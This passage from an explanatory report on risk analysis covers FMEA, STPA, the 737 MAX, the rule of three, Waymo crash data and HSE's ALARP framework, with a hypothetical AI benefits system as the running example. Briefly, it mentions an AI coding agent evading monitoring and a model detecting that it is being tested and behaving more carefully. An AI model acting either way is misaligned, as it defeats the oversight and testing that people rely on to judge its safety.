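Researchers have adapted both methods to AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to failures such as invented answers, changes in the documents that a model searches, and tools that time out, as well as organisational causes, such as staff not knowing whom to tell about a problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers failures that arise between AI agents working together, which an analysis of each agent alone could miss. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to systems that learn their behaviour by trial and error. The steps need reinterpreting because engineers never wrote down the rules such a system follows.

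Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, carried out a more detailed analysis of an AI coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They used STPA and two related methods, and each found different problems:

- STPA found that a command to shut down the agent could come too late to prevent harm, for example because the company's approval process was slow or a warning was stuck in a queue.
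- A method for examining early plans found actions with no named person responsible, including the authority to pause the system.
- A method for studying everyday work found that safeguards could weaken without any one of them failing. Staff might grant more and more exceptions, for example, or reviewers might read the agent's explanation of its code and then check the code less independently.

They did not confirm that any of these problems occur in practice and, without operational data, chose not to rank them. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which may have affected what they considered. Their method for studying everyday work assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded monitoring.

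Language models can also help with the analysis. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that they speed up the drafting of an FMEA and suggest new failures, but score severity, likelihood and detection inconsistently, so people need to check the results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool of this kind. The hazards it found included unlogged model calls and a report issued with unresolved errors.

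### The Boeing 737 MAX

An analysis can identify the right hazard but still fail because of a wrong assumption about people. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

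According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had considered that its MCAS software might activate when it should not. Boeing classified this hazard as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the safety requirements are.

Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately to correct it. It made the same assumption for all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed this.

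Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but its engineers made the simulator move the tail surface that MCAS controls without simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the same fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. Faced with several alerts at once, the pilots did not immediately follow the procedure that Boeing expected. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered all but the last few.

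A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several of these movements, they switched off the electric control of the tail surface and landed safely. Recovery was therefore possible, but even this crew responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts could affect pilots. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports for its account of the flights.

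Boeing had used functional hazard assessment, which classifies failures by how severe their effects are. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than this kind of analysis. STPA would have prompted Boeing to ask what the pilots would see and what they might wrongly believe. But Boeing already knew about the hazard, so a different method would have helped only if its analysts had used it to question their assumption.

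The benefits office could make a similar mistake if it assumed that people it wrongly refused would appeal promptly. A test in which volunteers read a single refusal letter might seem to confirm this, but a real applicant may open it alongside a rent demand and a notice about another benefit, and put it aside.

### Shadow running, pilots and staged release

Some assumptions can be tested only on real work. In shadow running, the system decides real applications but nobody acts on its decisions. The office could have it decide all 4,000 applications a week while caseworkers, who do not see its answers, make the decisions that count. Staff would then compare the two sets of decisions. A senior caseworker would need to read the files where the decisions differ, because caseworkers make mistakes too. They would also need to read some of the files where the decisions match, in case both are wrong.

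Shadow running can reveal payslip layouts that nobody had listed, without exposing applicants to the system's errors. It could also reveal the scanning problem, if caseworkers usually ask the post room before they refuse someone. But it can't show how people respond to the system's refusals, because applicants never receive them.

A pilot can show this, because the system makes real decisions for a small group. If the office starts with 200 applications a week in one district, it can expect about 40 refusals. Caseworkers could read all 40 before posting them. This would protect applicants, but the pilot would not show how the office would cope without that check.

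A pilot of this size is also unlikely to reveal rare faults. The office's limit allows one uncorrected wrongful refusal per 1,000 refusals, or about one every 25 weeks at 40 refusals a week. A few weeks without a known error are therefore weak evidence that the office will keep to its limit. The office would have to work out separately how many cases it needs to test this.

In a staged release, the office expands the system in steps, perhaps from 200 applications a week to 1,000 and then to 4,000. This can reveal problems that depend on volume. If one in five applicants is refused and one in ten of those appeals, the office will receive about four appeals a week at first and 80 by the last step, which may overwhelm a team that handled four easily.

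The office should decide beforehand which results would stop the expansion, and make each stage long enough for those results to arrive. If appeals take eight weeks, an office that expands after four will have seen almost none of their outcomes. The office also needs to keep enough caseworkers to take back the work, so that it can reverse a stage that goes badly.

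## Estimating how much risk remains

Suppose the benefits office runs its AI system on 3,000 past applications, and senior caseworkers who check the results find no wrongful refusals. The system could still exceed the limit of 40 uncorrected wrongful refusals a year, because a system that wrongly refused 200 people a year would have about a 5% chance of passing the same test.

### The rule of three

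The rule of three is a quick way to work out how high a failure rate could be when a test has found no failures. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

To derive it, let p be the chance that any one trial fails. The chance that one trial succeeds is 1 − p, so the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

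(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. Some surgeons were claiming that their operations had caused no deaths or complications.

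For the benefits office, the upper limit is 3/3,000 = 0.1%, or 200 wrongful refusals among its 200,000 applications a year. The true figure is probably lower, but the test can't rule out 200. To show that the system wrongly refuses at most 40 applications a year, or 0.02%, the office needs to test 3/0.0002 = 15,000 applications and find no wrongful refusals.

At 4,000 applications a week, shadow running would supply 15,000 in just under four weeks. The system would refuse about 3,000 of them, and checking those refusals would take longer. If a senior caseworker needs half an hour for each file, the checks would take one person 1,500 hours, which is most of a working year.

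A system that averaged 20 wrongful refusals a year, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by getting through 15,000 applications without an error. The office could allow one error by testing about 23,700 applications, or two by testing 31,500, but it has to choose the number before testing begins. Extending a test of this kind after a failure makes an unsafe system more likely to pass, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which deals with automated driving.

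The test counts every wrongful refusal, but the limit covers only those that nobody corrects. If caseworkers and appeals corrected half of all wrongful refusals, the office could tolerate 80 before correction and would need only 7,500 clean cases. It would also need evidence for that correction rate.

A clean result is also weaker evidence if people didn't look carefully for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the senior caseworkers recognise only 80% of wrongful refusals, the office needs 18,750 clean cases instead of 15,000.

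### Rare and grave harms

The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. If the office had to show that it makes at most four errors a year, it would need 150,000 cases without an error, which is nine months of applications. The acceptable rate is usually far lower for failures that kill people.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, such as a flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and these systems are so expensive that engineers can rarely test more than ten copies.

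Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in real life but can be tested quickly. Engineers may be able to show very high reliability for these systems in a reasonable time. The benefits system is an example, because a computer could process a year's applications in much less than a year. However, someone must still determine whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it.

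*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, does similar calculations for autonomous vehicles. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

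| What testers want to show | Highest acceptable rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits system keeps to its limit | 1 wrongful refusal in 5,000 applications | 15,000 applications |
| Autonomous cars injure no more people than human drivers | 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Autonomous cars kill no more people than human drivers | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
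| Flight software is safe enough for life-critical use | 1 failure in a billion ten-hour flights | 3 billion flights |

Autonomous vehicles will have some fatal crashes, and showing that they are safer than human drivers takes more evidence than showing that they are no worse. If they caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before they sold the cars. They recommended adding other methods, such as simulation and pilot studies, and adopting rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

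Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that only relatively modest claims of software reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most safety-critical software, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

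### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND report's best-known calculation ten years earlier. By the company's own analysis, its cars were in roughly 180 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the approximately 1,020 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The analysis counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

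Waymo's research team built the human benchmark from public data and published it in peer-reviewed journals. The team used police crash records from the areas where Waymo operates and estimates of the miles people drove there. They included only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.

The team also raised the injury crash figure for human drivers, because the US road safety regulator estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. The national estimate may not fit these cities, but the correction accounts for little of the reduction, which would still be about 74% without it. The team could not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

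The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk or tired ones, and cars of all ages, but a stricter comparison gives a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for the overall driving population and 90% lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

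The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, though in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because US companies must report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

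In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. The IIHS study makes that view hard to defend for injury crashes on the city streets where Waymo operates, but the view remains reasonable for other companies and other kinds of road. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) similarly point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

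Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes statistically. At the 2013 US average, human drivers would have about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would only just be strong evidence of a lower rate. There has been at least one death. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, landed in the path of another car and died. With one death in n miles, the upper bound on the death rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human average.

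Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, about three instead of 58. This makes a higher death rate less likely, but three crashes are too few to show how often such crashes are fatal.

Showing that driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers may not take billions of miles, because a large difference can be detected in fewer miles than a small one. If their death rate were 80% lower, about 580 million miles of driving would give an 87% chance of showing that it was lower. But Waymo collected most of its miles by carrying paying passengers on public roads, so it could not have used those miles to decide whether to start the service. For that decision it relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

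### When test results do not carry over

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of failure as a real case, but both assumptions are often false.

**Test cases may differ from real ones.** ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, uses the same formula as the rule of three to set how far a car must drive without a hazardous event. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that the result is valid only if the test route covers enough of the hazardous situations the car will meet, including ones nobody has identified.

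The mix of applicants at the benefits office could change. Suppose the system makes mistakes only with irregular payslips, and wrongly refuses one in 500 of the people who send them. If these people make up 5% of applicants, the system wrongly refuses 20 of them a year. If a recession raises their share to 15%, it wrongly refuses 60, even though it reads payslips as accurately as before.

Butler and Finelli treat each repaired version of a program as a new program whose reliability is unknown. Each repair usually reduces the failure rate, so engineers can try to predict the new version's reliability from the trend. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. To make the program reliable enough for flight, however, engineers would need about 340,000 years of testing to find the last fault they had to remove, even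 if that trend continued perfectly.

Waymo's figures average over all its software releases, so they can't show that the latest one is safe. If the benefits office received an update every month and wanted new evidence each time, it would have to test the system on 15,000 of the roughly 16,700 applications that arrive in a month. Rerunning old test cases takes less work and can show that an update has broken something, but if the provider has already used those cases to correct the system, good results on them are weak evidence that it will handle new applications well.

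**One fault can affect many people at once.** In April 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Understanding AI describes the incident as an apparent sudden shutdown of the whole service. A long record of unrelated trips would give little warning of such a failure.

Shared faults also reduce the number of independent cases in a test. Suppose the 3,000 past applications came from the staff of 100 employers, each with its own payslip layout, and the system reads a given layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The office has then tested only 100 independent cases, one for each layout, and up to 3% of other layouts could still cause errors.

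Installing a second system to check the first does not avoid this problem. If each system wrongly refused one entitled applicant in 100, and their errors were independent, both would wrongly refuse only one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue that engineers cannot simply assume this independence, even for programs written by separate teams. Two AI systems trained on similar payslips may well misread the same applicants' payslips.

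**A model may detect that it is being tested.** Test cases taken from past applications have old dates, and they may arrive in a batch at night or without the usual correspondence. If the model detects these signs and behaves more carefully in response, its test results will be better than its results in real use. Adding more test cases won't help, because the model can detect those too. The office would do better to make tests indistinguishable from ordinary work, for example by shadow running on live applications, and check whether the error rate changes once the decisions count.

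### What an average hides

Expected harm is the average harm over many repetitions. To calculate it, an analyst multiplies the probability of each outcome by the harm it would do and adds up the results. If a system handles 200,000 applications a year, and each has a 0.02% chance of ending in an uncorrected wrongful refusal, the expected number of such refusals is 40 a year.

A system could also average 40 wrongful refusals a year if it made no errors in most years but had a 1% chance each year of a fault that wrongly refused 4,000 people. The office could handle 40 scattered errors in the normal way. It might have no means of helping 4,000 people at once, and after several good years it would have no sign that anything was wrong.

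Averages can also hide severe losses. If 39 people each lose £50 and one loses £8,050, the average loss is £250, an amount nobody lost. The office could instead report how many people fall into each band of loss. It should also separate losses it can repair from those it can't. It can compensate an applicant for paying her two months late, but if she was evicted in the meantime, the money won't give her back her home.

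Harm may also fall mostly on one group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that analysts can apply the rule of three to subgroups such as age or gender. If 150 of the 3,000 past applications included irregular payslips, the upper bound for that group is 3/150, or 2%. If 10,000 such applicants apply each year, the system could wrongly refuse 200 of them, even though the test found no wrongful refusals.

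The engineer Philip Koopman warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list, that a good overall rate for self-driving cars can hide "risk hot-spots", including the transfer of risk from one group of people to another. A robotaxi might protect its passengers but endanger pedestrians. Waymo's figures do not suggest this, since injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93%. But progress was uneven across types of crash. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

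### Using earlier evidence and expert judgement

When a test is too small to establish the failure rate by itself, an analyst can use Bayesian statistics to combine the results with what people already know. Before the test, the analyst describes the plausible failure rates. This description, called a prior, is then updated with the results.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, recommend using informative priors when a test produces no failures. Their priors have two parameters, *a* and *b*, and represent knowledge equivalent to having seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* further trials without a failure, the expected failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

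Suppose the managers have evidence from another benefits office that uses the same system, and they count it as one wrongful refusal in 10,000 applications. After 3,000 cases of their own with no wrongful refusals, the expected rate is one in 13,000, or about 15 a year, with a 5% chance that the true figure is above 46. If the other office has very different applicants, the managers might count its evidence as only one wrongful refusal in 1,000 applications. The expected number is then 50 a year, with a 5% chance that the true figure is above 150. Because the result depends so much on how far they trust the earlier evidence, the managers should record how they chose the prior and show the result with other reasonable choices.

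Winkler and colleagues' own example has the same weakness. Doctors give 167 patients a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, and none has a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old risk, which seems too pessimistic if the two agents are similar. A prior centred on the old risk gives an expected rate of 0.022%. That is about a seventh of the old risk, which may be too optimistic after only 167 patients. The estimate is so low because the prior carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients.

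They also warn against using the upper bound as a cautious substitute for the expected rate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The estimated chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound for the false alarm rate, and 5.3% using an expected rate based partly on medical experts' advice. The upper bound made a real illness look less likely because it overstated how often the test gave false alarms.

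Experts can supply a prior when there are no counts. Winkler and colleagues find it fairly easy to ask an expert for an expected rate and for a value that the expert thinks the true rate has only a 5% chance of exceeding. The benefits office could ask several experienced caseworkers for both numbers before they hear each other's answers, and later compare their estimates with real counts. These checks matter because confident experts can be wrong, as Boeing's engineers were about how quickly pilots would respond to the 737 MAX's faults. There are no counts to check against for catastrophes that have never happened, including those that some people fear from the most capable AI models.

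### Allowing for hazards nobody has identified

If the office estimates its risk by adding up the hazards on its list, it leaves out any hazard that isn't listed. A test of the whole system on real applications includes errors from any cause, so the office can use it to find out how much the list misses.

Suppose shadow running reveals ten wrongful refusals, and staff trace seven to hazards on the list and three to causes nobody had thought of. If the office expects the listed hazards to produce 21 uncorrected wrongful refusals a year, it can use the same proportions to estimate nine more from other causes, or 30 in total. The estimate is rough because, with only ten errors, the true share from unlisted causes could be as high as 65%, which would bring the total to about 60. After staff add the three new causes to the list, they need a fresh sample to see how much the longer list still misses.

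Engineers sometimes add a general safety margin instead. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates how far autonomous cars must drive without a death to show that they are twice as safe as human drivers. It then doubles that distance to 844 million miles as a safety factor. With the same factor, the benefits office would test 30,000 applications instead of 15,000. The larger test is more likely to reveal rare faults, but the factor of two is a convention and does not measure how many hazards remain unknown.

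Whichever method the office uses, it should state its allowance for unidentified hazards separately from its estimate for known ones. Its record might give 21 errors a year from known hazards and nine from unidentified ones, with the range for each, the software version, and the months the test applications came from. The office should also name the harms the figures leave out, such as eligible people not applying because they distrust the system.

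## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Once the benefits office has estimated how many wrongful refusals will go uncorrected, it needs a rule for deciding whether that number is acceptable. Its limit of 40 a year is one such rule. Regulators, economists and philosophers have proposed others, and the same estimate can be acceptable under one rule and unacceptable under another.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK Health and Safety Executive's account of how it makes decisions about dangerous activities, divides regulators' rules into three types. Equity-based rules give everyone a right to some minimum protection, usually by setting a limit on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. Utility-based rules compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Technology-based rules require the best available controls in all circumstances.

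HSE thinks none of these three approaches works in every situation. Limits are often based on unrealistic worst cases. Cost comparisons don't limit how high a risk can be. Requiring the best technology would mean that furniture makers had to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

### Fixed limits

HSE combines the rules in a framework with three regions. An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A tolerable risk is one that people will put up with for the sake of a benefit, provided that those responsible assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that HSE would not usually ask for more precautions. For risks of death, HSE suggests these boundaries:

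| Boundary | Risk of death to one person in a year |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable for workers above | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above, for members of the public on whom others impose the risk | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable for both below | 1 in 1 million |

A limit stops an organisation from trading away one person's safety for a large enough gain to others. It is also easy to check, and managers who set it before testing will find it harder to talk themselves into accepting a system they have already paid for.

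Choosing the number is difficult. HSE calls its figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000, but this does not show that building sites needed no further precautions. HSE also considers the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. The figure therefore reflects a political judgement about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

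The benefits office can't use these figures, because they cover only deaths, but it can learn from HSE's choice to apply its main limits to each person. The office's limit of 40 errors applies to the total. Averaged over 200,000 applications, 40 errors is a risk of 1 in 5,000. If all 40 fall on 10,000 applicants with irregular payslips, their risk is 1 in 250, or 20 times the average, but the office still meets its limit. It could prevent this by also limiting the risk to the most exposed group.

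The office could also set a separate limit for a single fault that wrongly refuses thousands of people at once. HSE treats disasters separately because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each.

### As low as reasonably practicable

An organisation that has met a risk limit may still be able to prevent more harm at little cost. British health and safety law therefore requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive treats this as equivalent to reducing them "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

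The key case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

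HSE gives its inspectors several rules for applying this test:

- An organisation can't plead that it is too poor to afford a precaution.
- It must subtract any savings that the precaution brings from its cost.
- If several options pass the test, it must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.
- It must allow for risk that a precaution moves to someone else. A fan that blows fumes out of a workshop protects the workers but exposes the neighbours.

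The last rule would matter if the benefits office staffed an extra review with people from the team that pays new claims. Other applicants would wait longer for their money, and the office should subtract that harm from the benefit of the review.

According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, organisations can decide the great majority of cases by following established good practice, and formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis are for high hazards and for complex or novel situations. An AI system that refuses people benefits is probably novel enough to need a cost-benefit analysis. Even then, HSE does not allow an organisation to rely on the analysis alone, and HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* adds that it cannot justify an intolerable risk.

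### Whether to pay for a second review

The office's test on 3,000 applications could not rule out 200 wrongful refusals a year, so the office plans for that number. A first review by caseworkers catches 60% of them and leaves 80, twice the limit of 40. A second review would catch half of those and leave 40, provided the second reviewers do not miss the same errors as the first. It would cost €200,000 a year, or €5,000 for each of the 40 errors it prevents.

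If each uncorrected refusal does €8,000 of harm, as the office assumes, the second review would prevent €320,000 of harm for €200,000. To apply HSE's checklist, the office divides the cost of the review by its benefit and compares the result with a "disproportion factor", the highest ratio that does not count as grossly disproportionate. The ratio is 200,000/320,000, or about 0.6. Because this is below 1, the office should pay for the review even if it gives no extra weight to safety.

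With a disproportion factor of three, the office would have to pay up to €24,000 to prevent each error. The second review passes even without this factor, but the factor affects whether the office can stop there. The table shows the results if each further review also costs €200,000 and catches half of the remaining errors.

| Review | Errors averted | Errors left | Cost per error averted | Cost divided by harm | Required without a factor? | Required with a factor of three? |
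|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 40 | 40 | €5,000 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 20 | 20 | €10,000 | 1.25 | No | Yes |
| Fourth | 10 | 10 | €20,000 | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| Fifth | 5 | 5 | €40,000 | 5 | No | No |

Without the factor, the office stops at 40 errors. With it, the office must continue until only 10 are left, although it has already met its limit. The third and fourth reviews together cost €400,000 and prevent €240,000 of harm, so an economist might object that they waste €160,000. The main replies are that the office pays the money while other people suffer the harm, and that the estimates could be wrong.

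The figure of 200 wrongful refusals, for example, is the top of a range. If the system wrongly refuses only 100 people, the first review leaves 40 errors and the second averts 20 of them, at €10,000 each. The second review then fails a plain comparison of cost and harm but still passes with a factor of three. The estimate of €8,000 of harm per error is also uncertain. With 200 wrongful refusals, the second review passes the plain comparison if each error does at least €5,000 of harm, or about €1,700 with a factor of three.

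HSE's checklist warns that the inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. An organisation that rejects a precaution by a smaller margin than that has not made a convincing case, unless it has already used the most cautious figures.

The result also depends on how the office groups its options. HSE tells inspectors to compare each option with the present situation. Compared with having only the first review, a package of four more would avert 75 errors for €800,000, or about €10,700 each, which passes with a factor of three. But the last review in the package would avert only five errors, at €40,000 each, and would fail on its own. The office should therefore also cost each review separately.

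HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion becomes gross. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures HSE gave to a 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. These were a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

Even a high factor may justify only modest spending on a rare disaster. In the checklist's example, an explosion at a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300 at 2003 prices. With a factor of ten, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

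### The dispute over gross disproportion

The test has critics on both sides. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the UK government commissioned, argues that ALARP sometimes forces companies in the nuclear industry to keep reducing risk even when the benefit is negligible. One of its examples is a regulator's target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose that a member of the public receives from a nuclear site. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The regulator derived the target from HSE's figure of one death in a million. It is officially a guide for inspectors, but the taskforce found that companies and regulators treat it as an objective.

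The taskforce also objects that ALARP leaves out wider benefits. An organisation compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes, but doesn't count what other people lose if the precaution delays something useful, such as low-carbon electricity. This is a weakness in the test itself. The ratchet comes more from how people apply the test, since an office that did the calculation properly would stop after the fourth review.

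The gross disproportion test also faces a legal objection. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 remark from the UK's highest court that the test is "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail's law firm had urged the taskforce to recommend a test of what is proportionate instead, and it did.

In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry and to have experts clarify what counts as tolerable there, but not to revise HSE's framework. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* at the end of September that some of the clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late. HSE is reviewing its ALARP guidelines but does not intend to change the framework's principles.

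Other critics think the law already gives too little protection. An article from ETUI-REHS, a trade-union research institute, argued that the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" deny British workers some of the benefits of European safety law. The European Commission took the UK to court over the clause but lost in 2007. In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone object that the current nuclear reforms rest on assumption and downplay safety risks.

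### Weighing costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis can also help decide whether to run a system at all. If the AI system saved the office €3 million a year and left 80 errors at €8,000 each, the saving would far exceed the €640,000 of harm. This method is appealing because it counts everyone's gains and losses on one scale, but it lets a big enough saving justify almost any harm. On these figures, the saving would still exceed the harm if the office left nearly 375 wrongful refusals uncorrected.

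The calculation also requires an estimate of how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer this from behaviour. He compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits, assuming that society had reached an acceptable balance by trial and error. He concluded that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. He also found that the accepted risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

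In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested Starr's assumption by asking people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought that the current risks were too high, and their ratings of an activity's risk had little relation to their ratings of its benefits. But when asked what level of risk would be acceptable, they allowed more risk for greater benefits.

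Seventy-six members of one organisation don't represent the public, but their answers still undermine the assumption that people find the risks they live with acceptable. People may live with a risk that they don't know about or can't avoid. Both studies do support giving extra weight to risks that people have not chosen. Benefit applicants face such risks, because someone who needs the money can't apply to a different office.

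### At least as safe as people

Lawmakers have often compared automated vehicles with human drivers. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry concluded in 2017 that the state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving.

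Requiring a system to do at least as well as people suits most automation, which replaces something people already do, and it prevents a regulator from banning a system for errors that people make more often. But the result depends on which people the system has to match. The average driver is sometimes drunk or tired, and so is easier to match than a careful and competent one. If caseworkers at a benefits office would leave 100 wrongful refusals uncorrected in a year, but only 30 if they all worked as carefully as the best of them, a system that leaves 80 is better than the average and much worse than the best. An office with a poor record could also satisfy the rule with a poor system.

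The comparison with caseworkers and the fixed limit can lead to opposite decisions. With only the first review, the system leaves 80 errors, which is fewer than the caseworkers' 100 but more than the limit of 40. If the managers keep to the limit and return to the caseworkers, 20 more people a year will suffer an uncorrected refusal. If they waive the limit whenever people do worse, they lose a strong reason to pay for the second review, which would spare another 40 people.

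The managers should therefore compare all their options, not just the current system against the caseworkers. The second review costs less than the harm it prevents and meets both rules. If it is unavailable, there is a good case for running the system with 80 errors as a temporary exception, because the alternative hurts more people. HSE's framework allows an activity with an unacceptable risk to continue for exceptional reasons. The managers would have to say openly that they had missed their limit, instead of raising it to 80 and reporting success.

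### Precaution and irreversible harm

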